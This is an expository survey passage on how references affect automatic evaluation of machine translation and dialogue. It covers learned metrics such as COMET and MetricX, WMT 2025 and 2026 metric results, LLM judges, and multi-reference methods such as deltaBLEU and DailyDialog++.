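COMET, a widely used learned metric, uses a language model to convert the source, the candidate and the reference each into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, even in different languages. A smaller network then computes a score from the three embeddings. Developers train the metric on past translations so that its scores come close to the ratings people gave them.

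A learned metric that takes the source as input could handle a bad reference better in two ways. If the reference contains a wrong name, a candidate with the right name still matches the source. Training on human ratings can also teach the metric which differences from a reference matter, because raters often give high scores to translations with quite different wording. But most references in the training data are good, and it is easier to compare two texts in the same language than in different ones. A metric can therefore learn to predict the ratings fairly well while hardly using the source.

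*Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) measured how much three metrics depend on the source and the reference. It scored each of 6,902 good translations in 14 language directions with its own source and reference, then with an unrelated source, and then with an unrelated reference. The table gives the average scores.

| Metric | Correct inputs | Unrelated source | Unrelated reference | Translations for which the reference mattered more |
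|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.446 | 99.5% |
| XCOMET | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.236 | 96.2% |
| MetricX-24 (lower is better) | 3.23 | 12.47 | 15.59 | 74.9% |

COMET's score hardly fell when the candidate translated a different text, as long as it matched the reference. Changing the reference affected the score ten times as much as changing the source. The newer metrics use the source much more. For translation out of English, MetricX-24 depended on the source and the reference about equally.

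An unrelated reference is an extreme case, and it affects every candidate for the same sentence. Kim and colleagues found that swapping in neighbouring sentences barely changed the ranking of systems. The experiment therefore shows that these metrics rely heavily on the reference, but it does not show how often this reliance leads to a wrong ranking.

General-purpose language models can also score translations when prompted, an approach called *LLM-as-a-judge*. *Lost in the Source Language* (Huang et al., 2024) tested such judges with the source, the reference or both. According to Gain and colleagues' summary, the reference consistently improved the judges' performance, while the source sometimes made it worse. This suggests that the models had trouble comparing texts across languages and used the reference to compensate.

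Newer judges seem to depend less on the reference. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), adding a reference changed Gemini 3 Flash's correlation with human raters by less than 0.07 and did not consistently improve it. References helped slightly more in *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026), where they raised tau on each of five criteria by 0.02 to 0.05. That paper tested texts with culture-specific terms, for which a reference can supply an accepted translation.

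### What training on human ratings changes

Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues (2023), in *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References*, tested whether training on ratings makes a metric less sensitive to machine-made references. They compared two versions of Prism, a metric based on a model that translates between 39 languages. Prism uses this model to "translate" within one language, and measures how probable the candidate is given the reference and the reverse. For an output y with |y| tokens (words or pieces of words) and an input x, the model's score is the average log-probability of each token given the ones before it:

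S(y|x) = (1/|y|) × Σ<sub>t</sub> log p(y<sub>t</sub> | y<sub><t</sub>, x)

Prism = ½ S(candidate | reference) + ½ S(reference | candidate)

The original Prism learned only from parallel text. The researchers fine-tuned a copy on pairs of translations that the same person had rated differently. For each pair, they penalised the model by

max(0, 0.1 − S(better | reference) + S(worse | reference))

If the better translation scores −0.90 and the worse one −0.95, the penalty is 0.05. The penalty is zero if the better translation leads by at least 0.1. A matching penalty covers the reverse direction, and a third term keeps training the model on ordinary translation. Neither version uses the source when it scores a candidate, so any improvement must come from comparing the candidate with the reference more effectively.

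The test used news translations from WMT's 2021 competition. It replaced the human references with system outputs in which raters had marked no errors, as a stand-in for post-edited text. The references for comparing two systems always came from other systems. The table gives averages over English–German, English–Russian and Chinese–English.

| Metric | Trained on ratings | Segment-level tau: human reference | Segment-level tau: machine reference | System-level accuracy: human reference | System-level accuracy: machine reference |
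|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | No | 0.119 | 0.112 | 73.8% | 64.7% |
| chrF | No | 0.157 | 0.126 | 74.1% | 61.4% |
| Prism | No | 0.218 | 0.208 | 77.0% | 64.0% |
| Prism, fine-tuned | Yes | 0.251 | 0.245 | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| COMET | Yes | 0.283 | 0.274 | 69.3% | 68.5% |

At the system level, the three untrained metrics lost 9 to 13 percentage points of accuracy with machine references, while COMET lost less than one. Fine-tuning reduced Prism's loss from 13 points to 9. Vamvas and colleagues overstate the difference between trained and untrained metrics when they describe it as stark, since at the segment level BLEU's tau fell by 0.007 and COMET's by 0.009. COMET's stability at the system level is also less impressive than it looks, because it was the least accurate of the five metrics with human references.

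The benefit of fine-tuning also depended on the language. With machine references, the fine-tuned Prism ordered six more pairs of systems correctly than the original in English–German and four more in Chinese–English, the languages of its training data, out of 78 pairs each. In English–Russian, which it had not trained on, it ordered one pair fewer correctly, and both versions lost about 20 percentage points.

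So training helps, but Prism was still affected. The experiment also left out the advantage a system gains when the references are post-edited from its own output.

### The case for dropping references

References cost money, often contain errors and are no longer clearly better than the translations they are used to evaluate. A metric that treats the reference as ideal penalizes any translation that improves on it. *Beyond Reference* (Noh et al., 2024) proposed a correction. Kim and colleagues describe it as subtracting a baseline for the reference from the metric's score, so that translations better than the reference can be scored more fairly. They add that neither this kind of correction nor dropping the reference has consistently outperformed ordinary reference-based scoring.

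In WMT's 2025 data, raters ranked the human reference above every other translation in five language pairs, but between about 9th and 13th out of some 20 translations in English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German. Lavie and colleagues compared how well each metric ranked systems in these two groups of language pairs. In the three pairs with poor references, agreement with the raters was about 0.15 lower for BLEU, chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1, but only 0.04 lower for COMET.

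Several small language models that used no reference did up to 0.20 better in the second group, which a bad reference cannot explain. The models were probably better at Russian, Chinese and German than at Estonian or Icelandic, which were in the first group. The languages could also explain part of the older metrics' decline, for example if the competing systems were closer in quality. But GPT-4.1, which also used no reference, declined by only 0.03, so the references probably account for most of the difference.

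Gain and colleagues argue that a metric without access to the source cannot, in principle, measure adequacy, because an adequate translation preserves the meaning of the source. Their example is "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", where "his" could mean either man's proposal. A translator may have to choose one reading, or may choose one out of habit. If that translation is the reference, a metric that compares only with it would penalise a translation that made the other choice or kept the ambiguity, although the source permits both. Such a metric also rewards a mistake that the candidate shares with the reference.

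This argument supports using the source but not necessarily dropping the reference, and Gain and colleagues would keep references as supporting evidence. It also doesn't settle which metric to use in practice. A metric that uses the source can still give inaccurate scores, while similarity to a good reference may predict human ratings well. Which happens more often is an empirical question.

### The surprising results of 2025

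The WMT25 evaluation task compared 48 metrics. For 14 of its 16 language pairs, professionals translated the references from scratch. The table gives average results for these 14 pairs, using soft pairwise accuracy at the system level and tie-adjusted pairwise accuracy at the segment level. GEMBA-v2 and TASER prompt OpenAI models to judge translations, and MetricX-25 is a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3. The two "sentinel" metrics are deliberately limited to one input each, the candidate for sentinel-cand and the source for sentinel-src.

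| Metric | Uses a reference | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER-No-Ref | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| Claude 4 | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | No | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | Yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
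| COMET | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25-QE | No | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| sentinel-cand | No | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| sentinel-src | No | 0.509 | 0.193 |

Language-model judges led at the system level, but the top three places at the segment level went to YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, none of which is trained on human ratings. Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and say it needs more analysis. They note that the texts were deliberately difficult, the segments were whole paragraphs, there were fewer segments than in earlier years, and the languages and output quality varied more. They also checked whether the older metrics did well at the system level because of soft pairwise accuracy, but ordinary pairwise accuracy gave nearly the same scores.

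Ties probably explain part of the segment-level result. Sentinel-src gives all translations of a text the same score, so it is right only when the raters also scored two translations equally. Its result of 0.193 means that this happened in about 19% of pairs. Random guessing without ties would be right in half of the other 81%, or about 40% of all pairs. Claude 4 was right in only 35%, probably because it often gave two translations the same round number, which counts as an error whenever the raters preferred one. It is unlikely to have been worse than random at telling good paragraphs from bad ones, since it ranked whole systems very well. WMT's adjustment doesn't fix this problem, because it can turn small differences into ties but cannot separate equal scores.

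COMET and MetricX also finished behind chrF, though by only about 0.015. Their scores are finely graded, so ties do not explain this. The choice of texts may also have helped chrF. To save money, WMT had people rate only the half of the texts whose translations differed most from each other, and it measured that difference with chrF.

### The 2026 results

The pattern did not hold in 2026. *Hy-MT3*, the report by Tencent's translation team, reproduces some of the official results for the eight language pairs that WMT prioritized. The system-level measure is still soft pairwise accuracy, but the segment-level measure is now Pairwise Difference Pearson.

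| Metric | Uses a reference | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | Yes | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | No | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| COMET | Yes | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| xCOMET | Yes | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| CometKiwi | No | 0.724 | 0.426 |

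SpBLEU is BLEU computed on pieces of words. The strongest language models now led at both levels without a reference, by a wide margin at the segment level. YiSi-1, which led at the segment level in 2025, is missing from Tencent's table, although WMT26 had planned to include it. It beat chrF only narrowly in 2025 and would have needed a much larger lead over chrF to match Gemini.

Better models are probably part of the reason, but several other things also changed. The new segment-level measure accounts for the size of score differences, so it penalizes a judge's ties less than the 2025 measure did. The human ratings came from contrastive ESA, and Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, warned before the results came out that nobody could know how those ratings would differ from earlier ones. The languages were also different. WMT26's post-edited and machine-made references may have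 put reference-based metrics at a disadvantage.

Dropping the reference does not by itself make a metric good. CometKiwi came last at both levels, and the judge based on the older Llama 3.3 did worse than chrF. The quality of the model mattered more than whether the metric used a reference. Even with these references, chrF ranked systems almost as well as the best judges.

### What a reference still adds

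The best evidence on the value of a reference comes from metrics that have two similar versions, one with a reference and one without. Lavie and colleagues also repeated their 2025 system-level analysis without the systems that developers might have tuned to score well on a metric. This left mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. The table combines the two comparisons.

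| Metric | All systems: with reference | All systems: without | Untuned systems: with reference | Untuned systems: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASER | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.840 | 0.836 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.727 | 0.681 | 0.749 | 0.747 |
| COMET and CometKiwi | 0.709 | 0.526 | 0.770 | 0.551 |

With all systems included, the reference improved MetricX-25's agreement with the raters by 0.046. Without the tuned systems, the improvement shrank to 0.002, which suggests that the reference had mainly protected the metric from being gamed. A developer can run a reference-free metric on any source text and keep the translation with the highest score, but cannot do this with a metric that needs a reference the organisers keep secret. This protection is incomplete, since COMET uses a reference and its agreement still rose by 0.06 when the tuned systems were excluded. Developers can probably tune a system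 to COMET on other texts that have references, which would explain the rise.

CometKiwi trailed COMET by about 0.2 in both comparisons, so the reference does more for a weak metric than protect it. For a strong judge, the benefit is small and hard to measure. TASER-Ref also beat TASER-No-Ref on the two language pairs that had no references, by 0.738 to 0.710 at the system level and 0.528 to 0.493 at the segment level. The two versions must therefore differ in some other way, and the reference cannot account for all of TASER-Ref's lead on the other 14 pairs.

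Without a reference, a metric relies more on its own model. A weak model may mostly reward text that looks like a good translation, regardless of what the source means. Sentinel-cand, which never sees the source, ranked the 2025 systems more accurately than CometKiwi, which does. MetricX and CometKiwi also gave high scores to fluent Russian text even though WMT's organisers needed references in Kazakh.

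In 2025, some systems translated into Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task called for Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues measured how well each metric identified the worst Serbian translations, using F1, which is 100% when a metric finds all of them without false alarms. A second human rater scored 86%, GPT-4.1 74% and GEMBA-v2 29%. chrF, which compares translations with references, scored 17%, so using references did not guarantee that a metric would catch the worst translations.

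Strong judges have a different bias. *M-GATE* (2026) warns that language models tend to favour their own output and are least reliable in languages they handle poorly. *Hy-MT3* contains a possible example. Tencent averaged the scores of two judges, one of which was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first among models that reason before they translate, about two points ahead of the next. With a judge from OpenAI, it came fourth. Both judges had references for these texts, so a reference may not prevent such a bias. But there were no human ratings, so DeepSeek may really have been the best.

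Repeating the judgment does not remove this bias. When Tencent's judges scored the same translation ten times, the scores had a standard deviation of only 3.3 points out of 100, compared with 15.6 for ten human annotators. Averaging the scores of several annotators cancels out some of their individual preferences, but repeated scores from the same judge all contain the same bias.

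## Dialogue: recorded replies as references

Two good translations of a sentence can differ in wording but must keep its meaning, while two good replies to the same message can differ in meaning too. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* gives the example of a caller reporting a break-in to the emergency services. In the original conversation, the operator asks "When was this break-in?" The table compares that question with three other good replies from the paper and an invented bad one.

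| Reply | Words shared with the original reply | Word pairs shared |
|---|---|---|
| "Was anything stolen?" | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| "Is anyone hurt or injured?" | 0 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| "I will send someone right away." | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| "How nice was this break-in?" | 3 of 5 | 2 of 4 |

The bad reply scores highest of the four on these counts. Even a metric that measured similarity of meaning perfectly would score the good replies low, because a question about injuries does not mean the same as a question about time. To score both questions highly, a metric would need either the conversation itself or more references.

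Researchers started using BLEU for dialogue when they treated replying as a kind of translation. In *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media*, Ritter, Cherry and Dolan (2011) trained a statistical translation system on about 1.3 million Twitter conversations, with posts as the source language and replies as the target. A standard program for linking words to their counterparts found an average of 1.7 links between a post and its reply, compared with 14 between a French sentence and its English translation.

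Replies to the same message share few words. Crowd workers wrote several replies to each message for *How to Choose How to Choose Your Chatbot* (2023). The average Jaccard distance between replies was about 0.9, so only about a tenth of the distinct words in a pair of replies typically appeared in both.

As a result, even people get low BLEU scores. Sordoni, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses*, collected an average of 3.6 approved human replies to each of 2,114 Twitter messages, then scored one reply from each set against the rest. The human replies scored 6.1 BLEU, a translation-based system 3.2 and random replies 0.3. A human translator scored 25.7 against two references in Papineni and colleagues' translation tests. The 6.1 figure is probably too high, because the researchers found the extra replies by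 searching for ones that resembled the original.

### How a reply becomes a reference

Someone has to write the references for a translation test, whereas dialogue researchers have usually cut off an existing conversation and used the next reply as the reference. This takes little work, but nobody wrote those replies to serve as a standard.

Ritter and colleagues noticed that some Twitter replies, such as "How have you been? I haven't talked to you in a while," ignored the post. They removed these by hand before comparing human replies with their system's. Even then, raters preferred the system's reply about 15% of the time.

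Sordoni and colleagues had crowd workers rate about 33,000 Twitter exchanges from 1 to 5. Only 4,232 (about 13%) averaged 4 or more. Some of the others may have contained good replies between friends, since the raters saw only three consecutive messages from each conversation. But a system with the same limited context can't be expected to produce those replies either.

Lowe, Pow and colleagues (2015), in *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus*, extracted 930,000 two-person technical support conversations from chat rooms for users of the Ubuntu operating system. A room could have 20 conversations going at once, so a program worked out who was talking to whom, mainly from the recipient's username, which people often typed at the start of a message. Some usernames were also common words, such as "the" and "stop". Messages without a name could leave holes in a conversation. The researchers filled some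 of these, but *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015) still lists missing messages among the problems with the data. When several people answered one question differently, the program turned each answer into a separate conversation, so the same question could appear more than once with different reference replies.

Scripted conversations are cleaner. *DailyDialog* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2017) collected 13,118 of them from websites for learners of English. Each usually keeps to one topic and lasts about eight turns. However, conversations written for teaching may repeat each other. In the paper's tests, the best system that copied replies from the training conversations scored 25.8 on BLEU with 1- and 2-grams and 19.4 with n-grams up to 4. Systems that wrote their own replies scored at most 22.0 and 0.9 on the same measures. The copied replies must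 have matched the references in long runs of words, probably because some test conversations had near-duplicates in the training data.

Recorded replies are also often dull. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) notes that "I don't know" is common in conversational data, and partly blames this for systems that give the same answer to almost anything. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *REAM#* that a dull reference gives a very high score to an equally dull reply. Literal references reward literal translations in a similar way, but there is weaker evidence that dull references mislead developers. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) changed how their system chose replies so that it gave fewer generic ones, and both its BLEU score and its human ratings rose. Back-translation, by contrast, had often improved human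 ratings and lowered BLEU.

### The 2016 test of borrowed metrics

Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, tested whether the metrics that dialogue researchers had borrowed from other tasks agreed with human judgment. They collected five replies to each of 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from the Ubuntu data: one random message from elsewhere in the data, two replies from programs that select existing replies, one from a neural network that generates its own, and one written by a person.

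Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5. The researchers excluded two who agreed too little with the others. Each metric compared the replies with the single recorded reply. The table gives each metric's correlation with the human ratings over the 100 replies from each source. BLEU-2 uses n-grams up to length 2, and the last three metrics compare word embeddings.

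| Metric | Twitter: Spearman | Twitter: Pearson | Ubuntu: Spearman | Ubuntu: Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| ROUGE | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Greedy matching | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Embedding average | 0.23 | 0.20 | −0.14 | −0.16 |
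| Vector extrema | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

Noisy ratings cannot explain these results, because when the researchers randomly split the raters into two halves, the halves' ratings had a Spearman correlation of about 0.95.

Even BLEU's modest correlation with human ratings on Twitter depends partly on trivial features. Only four replies had a BLEU-4 score distinguishable from zero, so smoothing determined the order of the rest. Removing punctuation and common words such as "the" lowered BLEU-2's Spearman correlation from 0.36 to 0.20. BLEU-2 also scored replies about 44% lower when their length differed from the reference's by six or more words, although people rated these replies almost as highly as the others (2.57 against 2.66).

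Liu and colleagues conclude that the metrics correlate very weakly with human judgment on the Twitter data and not at all on the Ubuntu data. The second conclusion is too strong for a sample of 100 replies, because a measured correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.16 to 0.23.

The test also used BLEU to score single replies, for which it was never intended. BLEU's Spearman correlation of 0.36 on Twitter corresponds to a tau of roughly 0.25, and Song and colleagues found a tau of 0.21 for BLEU on single translated sentences. By this rough comparison, BLEU did no worse on Twitter than in translation, though the Twitter task was easier because the replies ranged from random messages to human ones.

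BLEU looks better when it compares whole dialogue systems. With one reference per message, it favored the same system as Ritter and colleagues' raters in four of five comparisons, although no system's BLEU score was above 2. With several references, it matched Sordoni and colleagues' raters in all seven comparisons. Both studies included at least one easy comparison, against random replies in Ritter and colleagues' and against human replies in Sordoni and colleagues'.

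### A bad metric or a bad reference?

Liu and colleagues blame the metrics and urge researchers to move away from them. But every metric they tested used the same recorded replies as references, so their test cannot show whether the metrics or the references were at fault. They acknowledge that their correlations assume a single reference. The volunteers did not rate the recorded replies, so we don't know how many were dull or off topic.

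Two of the paper's examples suggest that both the single reference and the metrics are at fault. In the first, someone suggests going to see a film. The recorded reply rejects the idea, while another reply accepts it and mentions a new film about Turing. The two replies share no words, but a second reference that accepted the invitation might have shared some with the other reply. In the second example, someone says they have never felt so sad, and a system replies "i'm just so happy for you". Embedding metrics gave this a high score, probably in part because "happy" is close in meaning to "welcome" in the recorded reply. A different reference might have hidden the problem, but the score still wouldn't have depended on the rest of the conversation.

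More recent metrics do better. *DRE* (2025) found correlations below 0.4 for BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR on three dialogue datasets, and above 0.6 for most metrics based on large language models. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) cites the many appropriate replies to a message as a reason for using metrics without references. This evidence does not show how much of the older metrics' failure was due to having one reference. Measuring that requires scoring the same replies with the same metric against different references, as a team at Microsoft did in 2015.

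### Rating the references

Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015), in *deltaBLEU*, started with the 2,114 Twitter exchanges that Sordoni and colleagues had used for testing. For each one, they used a program to search 29 million other exchanges for the 15 whose message and reply most resembled the original pair. They treated the replies from those 15 exchanges, and the original message itself, as replies to the original message.

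Five crowd workers then rated each reply in its new setting from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from −1 to 1. The reply "the weather in russia is very cool", borrowed from a conversation about snow, got −0.7 as an answer to "aww, i can imagine their disappointment", a message about two cousins who had mistaken someone for the singer Rihanna. Some borrowed replies scored higher than the original. In one exchange, the original got 0.3 and a borrowed reply got 0.8.

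Sordoni and colleagues had found extra replies by much the same method, but kept only those that averaged 4 or more. Galley and colleagues kept them all and used the ratings as weights. Their metric, deltaBLEU, keeps BLEU's brevity penalty and changes the n-gram precision to

p<sub>n</sub> = Σ<sub>i,g</sub> max<sub>j</sub> [w<sub>ij</sub> × match(g, h<sub>i</sub>, r<sub>ij</sub>)] / Σ<sub>i,g</sub> max<sub>j</sub> [w<sub>ij</sub> × count(g, h<sub>i</sub>)]

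Here h<sub>i</sub> is the candidate reply to message i, r<sub>ij</sub> is the j-th reference for that message, and w<sub>ij</sub> is that reference's rating. The sums cover every n-gram g in the candidates. "Count" is the number of times g occurs in the candidate, and "match" is that count capped at the number of times g occurs in the reference. The maximum in the numerator covers only references that contain g.

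Each n-gram therefore gets the rating of the highest-rated reference that contains it, or zero if no reference does. The denominator is the maximum possible total, which the candidate would get if all its n-grams were in the highest-rated reference. When every rating is 1, the formula gives ordinary BLEU.

Suppose the call about the break-in has three references. "When was this break-in" is rated 0.8, and "is anyone hurt" is rated 0.6. The third, "i loved this break-in", comes from a chat about a crime film and is rated −0.9. The table gives the 1-gram and 2-gram precisions of two candidates.

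| Candidate | Ordinary BLEU | deltaBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| "was anyone hurt" | 3/3, 1/2 | 2.0/2.4, 0.6/1.6 |
| "i loved this" | 3/3, 2/2 | −1.0/2.4, −1.8/1.6 |

Ordinary BLEU gives the bad reply perfect precision because all of it occurs in a reference. Under deltaBLEU, "i" and "loved" each score −0.9, while "this" scores 0.8 because it also occurs in a good reference. In the good reply, "was" scores 0.8 and the other two words score 0.6 each.

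A negative precision has no logarithm, so the formula cannot score the bad reply alone. This rarely matters when the metric pools its counts over many replies, as long as the good matches outweigh the bad ones. Galley and colleagues scored sets of 100 replies in their main experiment.

To test the metric, they had crowd workers compare 12 pairs of systems drawn from a pool of seven. Six of the seven were based on translation or neural networks, and one replied at random. For each set of 100 replies, they took the difference between two systems' metric scores and correlated it with the difference in their human ratings. Both metrics used n-grams up to length 2. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

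| References | BLEU | deltaBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Original reply only | 0.260 | 0.280 |
| All replies rated 0.6 or higher | 0.343 | 0.405 |
| All replies | 0.318 | 0.484 |

The BLEU column varies the references while keeping the metric and the candidates constant, a comparison that Liu and colleagues' design did not include. Adding good replies raised BLEU's correlation with raters by about a third, so the use of a single reference partly explains their poor agreement. Adding the worse replies lowered the correlation slightly, since BLEU treats every reference as equally good, but this drop is well within the margin of error.

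DeltaBLEU handles diversity and quality separately. The set of references determines which wordings can affect the score, and the ratings determine how much each wording counts and whether it raises or lowers the score. Weighted this way, the worse replies raised the correlation from 0.405 to 0.484. Most of them had positive ratings, and Galley and colleagues found that the negatively rated ones added only a little, so the benefit came mainly from giving partial credit to mediocre replies. DeltaBLEU's best result has a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.55, which barely overlaps with the interval for BLEU's best, 0.27 to 0.42.

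A correlation of 0.48 is still modest for sets of 100 replies. In Dreyer and Marcu's translation data, BLEU with one reference reached a correlation of at least 0.96 on sets of 64 sentences. The two tests are not strictly comparable, because Dreyer and Marcu correlated scores rather than differences between systems. But the gap is so large that a bigger test set probably compensates for having only one reference much less in dialogue than in translation.

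The method also requires many ratings. Collecting five ratings for each of 16 extra replies to 2,114 messages takes about 169,000 ratings, enough for 16 direct comparisons between systems on the same test set. A team that plans only a few comparisons would do better to have people rate the systems. The effort makes more sense for a public test set that many developers will reuse. *RADE* (2023) later used human-rated references to train an evaluator to judge whether the reference or the candidate fits the conversation better.

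DeltaBLEU's references are also less diverse than their number suggests, because the search favoured replies that resembled the original. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* argues that replies found this way do not reflect the natural range of possible answers. A search based on the reply "When was this break-in?" would tend to find more questions about break-ins and could easily miss "I will send someone right away."

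## Dialogue: replies written or generated to serve as references

Prakhar Gupta and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University paid people to write extra references, instead of searching old conversations for them, for *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019). They took 1,000 test conversations from DailyDialog, the collection from websites for learners of English, and made a context ending at each turn except the last. This gave 6,740 contexts, each with one recorded reply. A crowd worker wrote four more replies for each context.

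### Asking one person for four replies

The researchers asked for diverse replies and showed the workers good and bad examples. The interface rejected exact repeats and warned workers who kept answering too quickly. Afterwards the researchers discarded the work of anyone whose replies were consistently very short or rushed.

In a pilot on 100 contexts, they compared ways of dividing the work. They measured how alike the replies were with Self-BLEU, which scores each reply in a set against the others. Using 1- and 2-grams, Self-BLEU was 0.27 when four people wrote one reply each and 0.18 when one person wrote all four. People who write a single reply probably give the obvious one, while someone who has already written it has to think of something else. BLEU's inventors had wanted references from different translators for variety, but in this pilot, asking one person for several replies produced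 more variety.

Raters found 92% of a sample of the new replies appropriate or very appropriate, compared with 95% of the recorded ones. Because the new references were about as good as the old ones, the experiment mostly measures the effect of diversity.

### One reference or five

For 100 contexts, Gupta and colleagues collected a reply from each of four programs and one from a crowd worker. One program selected existing replies, and the other three were neural networks that generated new ones. Five workers rated each of the 500 replies from 1 to 5. The researchers then used each metric to score the replies both against the recorded reply alone and against all five references, keeping the highest of the five scores. The table gives the correlations between these scores and the human ratings. The last five metrics in the table compare embeddings.

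| Metric | Spearman: one reference | Spearman: five | Pearson: one reference | Pearson: five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| METEOR | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Embedding average | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
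| Vector extrema | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Greedy matching | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Skip-Thought | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.07 |
| GenSen | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

With one reference, only METEOR, vector extrema and greedy matching had a Spearman correlation distinguishable from zero, but with five references all eleven metrics did. In one example, a customer asks for the check and a system answers "sure, i'll grab it and be right with you". Raters gave this answer full marks, but its BLEU-2 score was only 0.03 against the recorded reply, "ok, how was everything?". The score rose to 0.33 once the references included "i'll be right back with it".

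Even so, no correlation reached 0.3. More references would not have helped much, because the correlation rose steeply up to three to five references, then slowly, and levelled off at about eight. Gupta and colleagues suggest collecting more replies for messages that can be answered in more ways. For example, "What did you do yesterday?" allows many more answers than "Would you like to dance?"

### Measuring whether a system can vary its replies

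Several references also make it possible to measure the diversity of a system's replies. The usual measures use only the system's output. *Distinct* divides the number of different n-grams by the total number of words, and Self-BLEU measures how similar the replies to one message are. A system can do well on both with replies that are varied but make no sense.

Gupta and colleagues used *recall* instead. The system writes several replies, y<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>2</sub> and so on, to a message with N references. For each reference r<sub>j</sub>, a metric d finds the reply that matches it best, and recall is the average of these scores:

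recall = (1/N) × Σ<sub>j</sub> max<sub>i</sub> d(y<sub>i</sub>, r<sub>j</sub>)

Suppose a system responds to the report of a break-in with five ways of asking when it happened. All five match the reference "When was this break-in?" but none matches the references containing a question about injuries or a promise to send someone, so recall is low.

To test the measures, the researchers showed raters five replies from each system. The raters marked the appropriate ones and then scored how many of those differed in meaning. Recall based on BLEU-2 had a Spearman correlation of 0.21 with these scores, compared with −0.13 for Distinct on 2-grams and −0.15 for Self-BLEU on 1- and 2-grams, reversed so that higher means more varied. The raters counted only appropriate replies, so recall may have done better partly because it also measures quality.

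### Replies that are wrong on purpose

*Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020) presents DailyDialog++, a larger collection with five new replies for each of 19,071 contexts drawn from the whole of DailyDialog. The researchers first removed repeated conversations, which left about 11,000 of the original 13,000. Annotators had to write replies of at least eight to ten words and avoid stock ones such as "Okay" and "Sure", and other annotators checked the results.

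For 11,429 of the contexts, annotators also wrote five replies that reuse words from the conversation but make no sense as answers. When one speaker boasts that push-ups are "a piece of cake", one such reply is "Would you like to eat a piece of cake before gym?"

Sai and colleagues first tested whether metrics could distinguish the good replies from random ones taken from other conversations, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. Going from one reference to four raised BLEU-2's accuracy from 58% to 69% and BERTScore's from 64% to 69%, so the extra references removed the neural metric's advantage over word matching. Both metrics still did poorly for such an easy task.

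DeltaBLEU, the version of BLEU that weights references by their ratings, did worse than BLEU-2 here, at 65%. Sai and colleagues gave it the good replies with a weight of 1 and random replies with a weight of −1. A random reply is not a mistake that systems are likely to make, so the negative weight may only penalise common words. In the original experiment, most of deltaBLEU's advantage came from mediocre replies with intermediate ratings, and this test had none.

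The deliberately bad replies were meant to fool metrics that use the conversation instead of a reference. Sai and colleagues' own metric, DEB, was trained on 727 million Reddit exchanges to judge whether a reply fits the conversation. It was right 88% of the time when the bad replies were random, but only 67% when they reused words from the conversation. Another neural metric, which used a reference but not the conversation, fell only from 73% to 68%. The reference therefore gave some protection against replies that merely sound relevant, much as keeping references secret makes translation metrics harder to game.

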